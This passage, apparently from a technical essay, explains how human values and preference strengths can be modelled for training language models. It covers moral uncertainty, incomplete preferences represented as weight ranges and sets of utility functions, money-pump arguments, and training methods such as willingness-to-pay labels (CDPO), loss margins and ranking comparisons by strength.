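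By their formula, the rate would exceed 10 in only about 0.3% of cases if p and q were equally likely to take any values between 0 and 1. But that probably understates the risk for trained models, because data with one forced answer per question pushes predictions towards 0 or 1, where the problem occurs.

To test this on a language model, the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. They fixed one comparison at 99%, varied a second from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and left the third pair out of the data. The model's preference on the missing pair swung from nearly 0% to nearly 100% after fairly small changes in the data. The Bradley–Terry formula also predicts a large swing, from 0% to 84% between the first two steps, but some of the model's jumps happened where the theory did not predict them.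 The experiment shows that fine-tuned models can be unstable in this way, but it only partly supports the formula as an explanation.

According to Xu and Kankanhalli, developers must either accept this fragility or deliberately weaken strong preferences in the model. They suggest that accepting it may suit a narrow model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour, while weakening preferences may suit a general-purpose model. They also recommend asking people to rank three or more options, because the probability of a complete ranking is less sensitive than that of a pairwise choice. This comparison is a little misleading, since a ranking model with the same scores makes the same fragile predictions about pairs. Rankings still help because someone who ranks A, B and C has compared A with C.

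A Bayesian estimate at least shows how fragile the inference is. Suppose a person picks A over B 98 times out of 100, and C over B 98 times out of 100. With a uniform prior on each rate, her chance of picking A over C could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 85%. A developer who sees that range will know to ask her about A and C directly, but one who sees only "50%" may think she is torn between them.

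### Uncertainty between whole moral views

So far the person's utilities have been fixed, and only the modeller has been unsure of them. A person can also be unsure which moral view is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a woman who could spend £20 on a meal out or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the facts but is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers.

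They represent her as having a credence, or degree of belief, in each of several moral theories. Each theory gives every option a "choiceworthiness", which measures how strong the reasons for choosing it are. Where the theories' scales can be compared, they recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

expected choiceworthiness of A = sum over theories of (credence in the theory × its score for A)

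The model then represents the person as a mixture of utility functions. Few people hold a complete moral theory, but the method also works for narrower questions, such as whether letting someone die is as bad as killing them.

A person's confidence that a value should come first can differ from how often she chooses it. A woman who is 60% confident that privacy should come first, and who acts on that view, will make the same choice every time she faces the same decision. So if a respondent chooses privacy in six answers out of ten, a modeller can't infer that she is 60% confident in it.

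The scores are hard to add up because choices among gambles leave each theory's zero point and unit arbitrary. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by a thousand changes nothing within that theory, but it gives the theory a thousand times as much weight in the sum. The philosopher Brian Hedden gives an extreme case, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the policy gets the higher combined score unless the person is more than 99.9999999% sure that only the average matters.

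Some philosophers conclude that theories can't be compared at all. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people easily compare two views that differ on one point. For example, killing animals is much worse if they have the same rights as humans than if they don't. MacAskill and colleagues also deny that Hedden's case shows a mistake. They argue that a moral view on which more is at stake should count for more. Similarly, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested before the first nuclear test that it might ignite the atmosphere, even a small chance of that rightly mattered a great deal.

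Another reply is to rescale every theory's scores to the same range or the same variance. MacAskill and colleagues object to this with the example of two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that also counts each animal at half the value of a human.

| Outcome | Only humans count | Animals count too | Animals count too, rescaled to the same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
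| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Rescaling implies that a person who comes to care about animals values humans only a fifth as much as before, which makes little sense. MacAskill and colleagues use equal variances only as a fallback, for theories that can't be compared. Even that use is open to doubt. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that methods of this kind can recommend a series of choices that is worse, in expectation, than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously.

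A third approach is to find something the theories agree on and use it as the common unit. That works for the two views about animals, which agree about humans. It works less well for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years. Saving a 16-year-old who will live nine more years is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If the person is 64, one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

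MacAskill and colleagues favour a universal scale. They argue that an option has an amount of choiceworthiness in itself, as an object has a mass, and that moral theories can disagree about that amount just as physical theories can disagree about an object's mass. This would explain what the comparisons mean, but it gives a modeller no way to measure them.

Another of their examples is more useful for that. A man doesn't know whether pleasure matters, achievement matters, or both do, but he is sure how he would trade them if both did. That rate puts the views on one scale. The respondent has already given such a rate for privacy and safety, because her switching point of 15% implies that violence is about 6.7 times as bad as revealing a message. Suppose she is 60% confident that only privacy matters here and 40% confident that only safety does. If the chance of violence is p, the expected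 loss is 0.6 × 1 from an alert and 0.4 × 6.7 × p from silence. The alert is better when p is above about 22%.

If the modeller instead gave both views the same range in every decision, p would no longer affect the result, and privacy would always win by 0.6 to 0.4. The assistant would stay silent even when violence was 90% likely.

The result still depends on a rate that the respondent doesn't know precisely. Her answers allowed any rate from 3.3 to 20, so the switching point could be anywhere from 45% down to 7.5%. If someone else is sure that privacy and safety would be incomparable even if both mattered, there is no rate for the modeller to find.

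## Modelling values as ranges, partial orders and degrees

When a person has no exact rate for trading privacy against safety, a modeller can still record which rates she rules out. Suppose the respondent is comparing AI assistants that each have a score out of 10 for privacy and another for safety. She is sure that privacy should get at least 40% of the weight and at most 70%, with the rest going to safety, but she can't narrow it down any further. If w is the weight on privacy, an assistant's overall score is

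score = w × privacy + (1 − w) × safety

| Assistant | Privacy | Safety | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.55 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 5.75 | 6.5 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.75 | 5.5 |
| A+ (A with better privacy) | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 6.025 | 6.85 |

A beats C by one point at every weight, so she prefers A to C. A beats B only when w is above 5/9 (about 0.556), so she has no settled preference between A and B. Mathematicians call a ranking like this, which orders some pairs and leaves others unranked, a partial order.

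A+ beats A at every weight, but it beats B only when w is above 0.526, which is inside her range. The improvement therefore does not settle the choice between A+ and B, which is the result the small-improvement test gives for incomparable options. A modeller who used only the midpoint of the range, 0.55, would conclude that she prefers B to A by 0.05 points and A+ to B by 0.225, when she holds neither preference.

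A bigger improvement to A can show where her range ends. Raising A's privacy score would not make it beat B at every weight in her range, because at w = 0.4 it would need more than 11.5 out of 10. Raising A's safety score from 3 to 5.4 would make it win at every weight in the range. If a safety score just above 4 were enough, the lower end of her range would be 0.5, not 0.4.

If the respondent has an exact weight that more thought or information would uncover, a modeller can put a probability distribution over the range, as in the last section. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that people can sometimes complete their preferences in several ways. More thought might lead her to 0.45 or to 0.65, depending on how it went, so she doesn't yet hold either weight.

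### Sets of utility functions

Each weight gives the respondent one utility function, so her range of weights gives her a set of them. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does not assume complete preferences. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, explains that an "Aumann utility" is a single function that gives a higher expected score to whatever the person prefers. But an option can score higher without being preferred. The midpoint weight of 0.55 gives a function of this kind. It correctly puts A above C, but it also puts B above A, and the scores alone don't show which of these is a real preference. Two of the 1962 paper's theorems needed correcting, and Aumann (1964) showed that one of them holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under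 a stronger continuity condition.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, used the whole set instead. Their theorem concerns preferences among gambles p and q, and says when there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for p as for q, for every u in U

For a finite list of outcomes, such a set exists exactly when the preferences meet these conditions:

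- Every gamble is at least as good as itself, and the preferences are transitive.
- Mixing p and q with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes how they compare. This is the independence axiom.
- If p stays at least as good as q while both change gradually, it is still at least as good at the point they approach. This is continuity.

These are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions without completeness. If the set contains only one utility function, the result is the standard theory. If it contains several, one option ranks above another only if no function ranks it lower. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) mentions someone unsure of her future tastes, and a car buyer weighing price, fuel efficiency, safety and style.

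Leonetti also answered a question that Dubra and his colleagues had left open. He proved that, for gambles with finitely many possible results, the theorem still holds when the set of outcomes is infinite but countable, meaning that one could number the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on. It can fail for larger sets. The texts that a language model could write form a countable set, so the theorem covers them.

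The set U is not quite unique, because stretching a function, adding a constant to it or mixing it with others in the set does not change the preferences. The weights 0.4 and 0.7 alone therefore give the respondent the same preferences as all the weights between them. In the example, the gap between two assistants' scores changes linearly with w, so an assistant that scores higher at both ends of the range also scores higher everywhere between them. To compare two options, a modeller therefore needs to check only the two ends.

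Leonetti also has a result for people whose preferences aren't transitive. It uses several sets of functions, and a preference holds when at least one function in every set agrees with it. If there are three functions and the sets are all the possible pairs of them, this amounts to a majority vote, which can represent the circular ranking of honesty, kindness and loyalty from the first section.

### Options that survive and options that win

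A modeller can use the range to shortlist options. One method drops an option only if a single rival beats it at every weight in the range. A stricter method keeps only the options that are best at some weight, which Levi calls "admissible". Both methods keep A and B and drop C.

The methods give different results for compromises. Suppose assistant D scores 6 on privacy and 5 on safety. It beats A only when w is below 0.5 and B only when w is above 0.6. No rival beats D at every weight, so it stays on the longer list. But D never beats both A and B at the same weight, so it is never the best option and the stricter method drops it.

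Both methods would keep a better compromise. An assistant with scores of 6.5 and 5.5 loses to B at w = 0.4 and to A at w = 0.7, but beats both at w = 0.55. A modeller looking for options that are best at some weight therefore has to check weights inside the range as well as at its ends.

D also exposes a problem with the theorem. A coin toss between A and B gives average scores of 6 for privacy and 5.5 for safety, which beats D at every weight. According to the theorem, the respondent must therefore prefer the coin toss to D, although she prefers neither A nor B to D. This breaks Negative Dominance, the principle that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should prefer at least one of its possible results to at least one of the other's. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete.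 Someone torn between privacy and safety may well want a moderate assistant rather than a coin toss between two extreme ones, but a modeller who represents her with a set of utility functions rules that out in advance.

### Score ranges and thresholds

A simpler approach gives each option a lowest and a highest score, and ranks one option above another only if its lowest score exceeds the other's highest. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, worked out when such intervals can represent someone's preferences among gambles. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, applied a model with upper and lower utilities to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. Their method needs only aggregate choices to set limits on how these utilities could be distributed across the population.

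Intervals lose information, though, because they don't record that two scores rise and fall together. A's score runs from 5.0 to 6.5 and C's from 4.0 to 5.5. These ranges overlap, so an interval model would leave A and C unranked, even though A scores a full point higher than C at every weight.

People may also fail to rank options because they can't tell them apart. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes an example from Duncan Luce about someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Luce imagined 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups. If a modeller records each of those pairs as a tie, it follows that the first and last cups are equally good, but the drinker prefers the first. An answer of "about the same" therefore doesn't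 always mean a tie. Similarly, someone might see no difference between an assistant keeping messages for 30 days or 31, and so on for each extra day up to a year, but still care whether it keeps them for 30 days or a year.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, therefore built a theory in which indifference need not be transitive. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved a simple version for finite lists of options. If the preferences meet Luce's conditions, there are a utility function u and a fixed threshold δ such that

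A is preferred to B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + δ

One of those conditions lets researchers tell thresholds from conflicting values. Let B+ be a version of B with a safety score of 8.5. Threshold and interval models both imply that if the respondent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, she also prefers A+ to B or B+ to A. With weights from 0.4 to 0.7, she has the first two preferences but neither of the others, so neither kind of model can represent her. A researcher could test the condition by improving each option once, with the same precautions as in the small-improvement test.

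*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* argues that choice data contain more information than standard economic models assume, because people notice a change only when it exceeds some threshold. A modeller could, for instance, count the just-noticeable steps between two options and use the count to measure strength. But the count may reflect how finely people perceive differences more than how much they care about them. A professional taster would notice many more steps than most people between two cups with different amounts of sugar, without caring more about sugar.

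### Degrees of preference

A modeller could also say that the respondent prefers A to B to some degree. In 1965 the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, which can have partial members. A fuzzy preference relation applies this idea to pairs of options by giving each pair a number r(A, B) between 0 and 1 for how far it is true that A is at least as good as B. In many versions, r(A, B) and r(B, A) need not add up to 1. If both are high, the options are about equally good, and if both are low, they are hard to compare.

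A degree of 0.7 measures how strongly a woman prefers A, while a probability of 70% measures how sure the modeller is that she prefers it. The modeller expects further evidence to push the probability towards 0 or 1, but the degree can stay at 0.7 even when the modeller knows everything about her. Similarly, looking at a door that has a 70% chance of being open will show that it is either open or shut, while a door known to be 70% open will still be 70% open after another look.

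Probabilities and degrees also combine differently. The probability that she both prefers A and doesn't is always zero. Under Zadeh's usual rules, the degree of "not X" is 1 minus the degree of X, and the degree of "X and Y" is the lower of the two. "She prefers A and she doesn't" would then be true to degree 0.3, which fits the way people naturally answer "I do and I don't" when a preference is vague.

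Degrees are hard to measure. One possible measure is the share of the respondent's range in which A beats B. Her weight on privacy runs from 0.4 to 0.7, and A beats B above 0.556, which is 48% of the range. A+ beats B in 58% of it, and A beats C in all of it. But the modeller could equally write her weights as a ratio of privacy to safety, which runs from 0.67 to 2.33. A then beats B above 1.25, which is 65% of the range, so the degree rises from 0.48 to 0.65 although nothing about her has changed. A probability calculated by treating every weight as equally likely has the same flaw, but a modeller can check it against later answers, while it is much less clear what would show that a degree is wrong.

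Blair and colleagues use "fuzzy preferences" more loosely, for people's views on vague values such as respect. They don't assign degrees, and instead use their dialogue to help people make the value more precise. That seems a better use of the idea for now, since a figure such as 0.48 is more precise than the person can be.

### Learning from answers that keep both options

In the example, the modeller already knew every assistant's scores on both values. Benavoli and colleagues show how a system could learn several utilities at once, if people are allowed to keep more than one option. Each answer consists of the options offered and the ones the person kept.

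They tested this on an invented person with two utility functions, representing her possible actions as numbers from 1 to 9. Offered 2.8 and 6.8, she kept only 6.8, which was better on both utilities (9.47 against 7.25, and 3.05 against 1.79). Offered 5.2 and 6.8, she kept both, because 6.8 was slightly better on the first utility (9.47 against 9.1) but 5.2 was far better on the second (8.88 against 3.05).

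The system starts with a Gaussian process for each utility and looks for pairs of curves that fit her answers. In any pair that fits, no kept option beats another kept option on both utilities, and no rejected option beats every kept option on either utility. After 100 choices, the system had recovered both curves, apart from stretching that leaves the order of the options unchanged.

This test was easy because the invented person made no mistakes and the system assumed the right number of utilities. Benavoli and colleagues describe how to allow for mistakes by replacing each strict condition with a probability. A deeper limit is that the method recovers only the order of the options on each utility. It can show that two of the respondent's considerations conflict, but not that her weight on privacy is between 0.4 and 0.7, and her choices don't show which curve, if any, represents privacy.

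A person might also keep both options because she can't tell them apart. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a threshold, so that she keeps both whenever the two scores are close enough. They count only conflict between several utilities as proper incomparability.

### Why a forced choice looks like a mistake

Now suppose the same person has to pick one option every time. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she settles each choice by weighing her utilities, and that the weight varies a little around an average t. If A leads B by g₁ on one utility and by g₂ on the other, then

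P(A over B) ≈ Φ( (t × g₁ + (1 − t) × g₂) / (τ × |g₁ − g₂|) )

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and τ is how far the weight typically is from t. The numerator is the average gap between the scores. The denominator is the noise, which is zero when A leads by the same amount on both utilities and large when the two leads are very different.

For the respondent, take t = 0.55 and τ = 0.05, which keeps nearly all her weights between 0.4 and 0.7. Against B, A leads by 4 on privacy and trails by 5 on safety, so she picks A about 46% of the time. She always picks A over C. The remaining two comparisons show the problem for a modeller:

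| Comparison | Average gap in score | How often she picks A+ |
|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 0.275 | Practically always |
| A+ against B | 0.225 | 68% |

A model with one utility function and the same noise everywhere would predict similar frequencies for similar gaps. It would treat her changes of mind about B as errors, although she has only been picking between options she can't rank. In the kidney studies, people's answers were also less steady when the comparison contained more trade-offs, which fits this account.

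It doesn't prove the account, because the same formula would also describe a woman who always has a definite preference but gives privacy a different weight from day to day.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues that preferences change systematically with how the options are presented, so the variation in people's choices is not all random error around complete preferences. A range of weights can explain such changes. A news story about a data leak might push the respondent's weight from 0.5 to 0.6, which would change her choice between A and B but never her choice between A and C.

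### Exploitation

Some decision theorists think that incomplete preferences are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose the respondent has A+ and a trader offers her B for it. She has no preference between them, so she accepts. He then offers her A for B, and she accepts for the same reason. She now has A, which is worse than A+ at every weight. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that a compelling money-pump argument shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

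The best-known money pump targets people whose preferences are circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap. A dealer can keep taking her money because she wants every trade. The respondent has nothing against either of her trades but doesn't want them, so the trader can't count on her to accept.

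She can also protect herself by remembering what she has given up and refusing anything worse, so once she has exchanged A+ for B, she turns down A. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions that may well be false. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems to show that agents with incomplete preferences need not follow strategies that leave them worse off, contrary to an argument by John Wentworth and David Lorell.

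The drawback of this protection is that whether she accepts A now depends on what she used to own. Defenders of completeness can also reply that an agent with complete preferences would do just as well without having to remember anything. That may be a good reason to build an artificial agent with complete preferences of its own, but it is a poor reason to attribute them to a person. If the exploitation argument works, it shows that she ought to rank A and B, not that she does, and a modeller who ranks them for her has made up part of her values. A system that trades on her behalf should still keep track of what it has given up.

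Gambles make it less obvious what she should do. Suppose one gamble gives her A if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, while another gives her B+ on heads and A+ on tails. The second gamble offers the same chances of better versions of the same two assistants. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she is rationally required to prefer it, even though she can't rank the two results whichever way the coin lands. A set of utility functions gives the same answer, since the second gamble's average scores are 6.25 and 5.75, against 6 and 5.5 for the first.

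### Paralysis

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) rejects completeness, the assumption that a person can rank all her options, as a description of people's tastes, because we recognise indecision in ourselves and others. The paper reports that people have often defended completeness on the ground that everyone makes a choice in the end, but someone who can't rank her options may still be able to act.

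Choosing doesn't require a complete ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who prefers one of five objects to all the others, and so never has to rank the other four. Even when no option is clearly best, any finite list contains at least one that no other option beats at every weight, so the respondent always has a defensible choice. A later section covers how a system should pick among several such options.

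The worry is more serious when the range is wide. If w could be anything between 0 and 1, the model could rank one assistant above another only if it were at least as good on both values, so it would be little help when the values conflict. But the range also shows which question to ask next. To choose between A and B, the respondent only needs to decide whether her weight is above or below 0.556. If she decides that privacy should never get more than 55%, B ranks higher at every remaining weight.

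## Training on how strong each preference is

Even if a developer collects graded answers or votes, the standard training loss doesn't use them. In Bradley–Terry and DPO training, each comparison counts as one win, whether it concerns a misplaced comma or a dangerous piece of medical advice. This equal weighting matters because training can't get every comparison right. A model has limited capacity, and a penalty keeps it from moving far from its starting point, so better answers to some prompts often come with worse answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons had a higher loss than before training. Training had traded these off against other comparisons without any information about which ones mattered.

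### The same answers from people who want different models

Whitfill and Slocum also proved that more data of the same kind can't solve this problem. Their proof needs only two prompts. Suppose one user asks whether her wedding poem is any good, and another sends an assistant a message that he wants kept private. Training can produce only two models:

- The candid model is honest about the poem but reveals the message.
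- The discreet model flatters the poet but keeps the message private.

Two people compare the answers, and both prefer the honest answer about the poem and the assistant that keeps the message private. One cares more about honesty and would rather have the candid model, while the other cares more about privacy and would rather have the discreet one. Because their choices are identical, any method that trains only on those choices must give them both the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because the two people agree on all of them.

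The theorem covers RLHF, DPO and any other method that learns only from which answer people preferred. It depends on a real trade-off between honesty and discretion, because if training could produce a model with both qualities, the two people would both choose it.

The Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each option. Whitfill and Slocum argue that these frequencies can fail to show how much an improvement matters. Almost everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, but the second improvement matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one person's choice per pair.

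The theorem assumes that people have complete preferences over models. Ordinary comparisons would be inadequate even without this assumption, because the two people in the proof have complete preferences and would still get the same model. The assumption matters more for the remedy, which is to train on how much a person would pay to replace any answer with any other. In a companion theorem, this training always finds a best model. But someone who can't narrow her weight on privacy further than 0.4 to 0.7 may have no best model and no exact sum she would pay.

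### Willingness to pay as a training label

To collect such sums, Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who judged more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, they picked the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. They reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than just picking. One pair with a high value, 6.34, contained a full answer about data structures and a reply that consisted only of a spreadsheet error. A pair with a low value, 0.13, contained two adequate explanations of "nuclear family".

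The payments were imaginary. The researchers cite evidence that this doesn't make a great difference, but the purchase experiments described earlier are less reassuring. Exaggeration is a problem only if a labeller inflates some sums more than others, for instance where one answer sounds nobler. Inflating them all by the same factor doesn't change which model she prefers.

The researchers also divided each labeller's sums by their standard deviation to put the five people on one scale. This corrects for differences in labellers' wealth and how they use numbers, but it also removes real differences in how much they care about the answers. For some of the data, the researchers asked labellers to value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of in money.

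The sums replace wins and losses in the training objective. If w is what a labeller would pay to get answer A instead of B, the reward model minimises

loss = (s(A) − s(B) − w)²

With w = 3, the loss is 4 at a score gap of 1, zero at a gap of 3, and 4 again at a gap of 5. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss on a single win, this loss rises again once the gap passes w, so even one answer per pair gives training a definite target. The same objective works without a separate reward model if DPO's formula, β · ln(p/q), replaces the scores. Whitfill and Slocum call this version cardinal DPO, or CDPO.

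On pairs kept out of training, CDPO's squared error in predicting the sums was 56% smaller than DPO's. DPO's larger error is unsurprising because it was not trained on the sums, but the result does show that the sums were not pure noise. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley–Terry on the grounds that the sums do not follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weaker, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two options and makes no assumption about how the gaps vary from one pair to the next.

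### Three experiments with uneven results

In the first experiment, labellers compared two models that gave different answers to only three prompts. They judged each prompt separately, then said which model they preferred overall. The training methods could adjust only one number, the mix between the two models, so DPO favours the model that won more of the three prompts, and CDPO favours the one labellers were willing to pay more for in total. The experiment tests whether total willingness to pay predicts the overall choice better than the number of wins.

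CDPO favoured the right model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%. They disagreed in only 48 cases. Judging from the reported percentages, labellers liked both models equally in 12 of those, CDPO was right in 32, and DPO was right in 4. This is clear evidence that the sums contain information about preference strength. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so CDPO's true advantage may be smaller.

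The second experiment simulated preferences by using an existing reward model to score pairs of answers and treating its scores as the truth. CDPO used the exact difference between the two scores, while DPO used only which answer scored higher. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, with each method. Answers from the CDPO model received about 50% more reward, and it had improved more after 2,000 training steps than the DPO model had after 14,000. No human labeller is this exact, so the result is closer to an upper limit on how much information about preference strength could help.

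The third experiment trained the same model on the labellers' own data, and its results were mixed:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the labeller preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, where the better answer had better content | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the better answer had better style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
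| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, judged importance and whether each difference was one of content or style. As the theory predicts, CDPO does better where more is at stake and worse on style. But both methods are close to chance on the basic measure, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The results also depend heavily on β, the weight of the penalty on drifting. At β = 0.01, CDPO favours the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. At β = 0.25, both favour it 34% of the time, which is worse than chance.

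The loss on style may also do harm. Claude's instructions counted tone as style, and much of the difference between a kind answer and a blunt one is tone. If labellers will pay little for gentler wording, a model trained on the amounts they offer will learn to give kindness little weight. That is right only if those amounts reflect how much the labellers care about kindness.

### Margins and weights

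Developers were using information about strength before anyone proposed willingness to pay. The usual method is a margin, the score difference that training demands between the preferred answer and the rejected one. If m is the margin, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

loss = ln(1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B) − m)))

At a score gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Two equal scores with no margin also give a loss of 0.69, so a gap equal to the margin m is penalised as if the scores were tied.

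Meta used margins this way for Llama 2 in 2023, setting larger ones where annotators said the chosen answer was much better. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) had GPT-4 grade the strength of each preference instead. These margins raised a reward model's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on comparisons that GPT-4 labelled and by 0.9 points, to 61.7%, on an Anthropic dataset.

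Margins can also produce a high loss when the model already ranks the answers correctly, which may push it away from the correct prediction. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives the example of a pair with a margin of 3 and a gap of 1 between the model's scores, where the loss is 2.13. The paper instead multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, which gives 3 × 0.31 = 0.94 for the same pair. This may also reduce the damage from labelling mistakes, because people make more of them when the preference is slight.

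A margin and a weight affect the respondent's scores differently. Multiplying the loss on each of her ten answers about honesty and kindness by 3 leaves the best gap at 2.20, but makes this question count for more when the model can't satisfy every comparison. Adding a margin of 1 to every answer raises the best gap to 3.10. Read as a Bradley–Terry score, that would mean she picks honesty 96% of the time instead of 90%. For privacy over safety, the same margin raises the gap from 0.41 to 0.73, and the implied frequency from 60% to 68%. After training with margins, developers can no longer convert scores directly into choice frequencies.

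Whichever method they use, developers have to make up the numbers, because annotators who click "much better" don't say whether they mean three times as much as "slightly better" or ten times. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes weights of 1 for "slightly better", 3 for "better" and 10 for "much better". It calls these weights margins, although they multiply the loss. Other projects use 1, 2 and 3.

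### Margins adjusted for noisy prompts

A margin based only on stated strength also ignores how clear the prompt was. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, published in September 2026, give each prompt a number q, which is meant to be larger where comparisons are noisier. They tried two ways of combining it with the margin:

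gap / q − m, or (gap − m) / q

Suppose the gap is 2, the margin is 1 and the prompt is noisy, with q = 2. Dividing only the gap by q gives 2/2 − 1 = 0 and a loss of 0.69. Dividing the whole difference gives (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. The first method raises the gap needed to meet the margin from 1 to 2. The second keeps it at 1 but makes the loss rise less steeply when the gap falls short.

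Most prompts in the data have only one pair of answers, so the noise can't be estimated separately for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues divided the prompts into five groups and trained five helper models, each on four of the groups. Each helper then scored the pairs in the group it hadn't seen, which showed how far its gaps were from the margins. A small network then learned from these results to predict q from the prompt, with q kept between 0.5 and 2. The most successful version also adjusts for the length of each answer, since longer answers otherwise produce larger gaps.

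The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset where people grade the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. They then used a separate reward model to compare the trained model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO. The table gives the results on 800 prompts and on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. SimPO is an existing method that adjusts for length but does not use stated strength.

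| Method | Uses stated strength | Wins against DPO | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | – | 16.4% |
| Margins only | Yes | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| SimPO | No | 58.9% | 15.3% |
| Margins and length adjustment | Yes | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Margins, length adjustment and q | Yes | 65.3% | 21.6% |

The full method also won 68.0% of comparisons on a smaller set of 400 prompts, which the researchers had used to choose between versions. It beat the version without q 57.7% of the time when the two were compared directly, so q seems to help.

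The evidence for the margins themselves is much weaker. Used alone, they barely beat DPO here. They did no better than DPO when both used a smaller model (50.6%), and they scored slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval. No reported run keeps q and the length adjustment but removes the stated strengths, so it isn't clear how much the strengths contribute to the 65.3%. Each result in the table also comes from a single training run, and automated judges made all the comparisons.

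Khorasani and colleagues note that q may reflect unclear prompts or the helper models' own errors, so it would also be a mistake to read it as a measure of people's doubt. In an earlier version, they tried to predict from the prompt how much annotators' graded answers would vary, but their predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual variation.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

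A method that uses only the order of the strengths avoids having to decide whether "much better" is worth three or ten. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, developed one that works with any sign of strength, including how quickly a person answers. It has four steps:

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means about the same thing throughout a group. For response times, a group might contain one annotator's answers, because four seconds can be slow for one person and fast for another.
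2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from strongest to weakest, for example from the fastest answer to the slowest. Write each one with the chosen option first.
3. Add an anchor at the bottom of each ranking, an imaginary comparison with a score gap fixed at 0.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

The last step needs a formula for the probability of a ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. It fills the ranking from the top, and at each place

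P(this comparison comes next) = e^(its gap) / (sum of e^gap over everything not yet placed)

Suppose the respondent answers quickly on honesty against kindness and slowly on privacy against safety, and the reward model currently gives these two comparisons gaps of 2.20 and 0.41. Raising e to these gaps gives 9 and 1.5, and the anchor counts as 1. The chance that the honesty comparison ranks first is 9/11.5, or 0.78. The chance that the privacy comparison ranks ahead of the anchor is 1.5/2.5, or 0.60. Multiplying these gives the ranking a probability of 0.47 and a loss of 0.76.

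If the reward model swapped the two gaps, the ranking's probability would be only 0.12 and its loss 2.14. The Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases, because the model scores the right winner higher each time.

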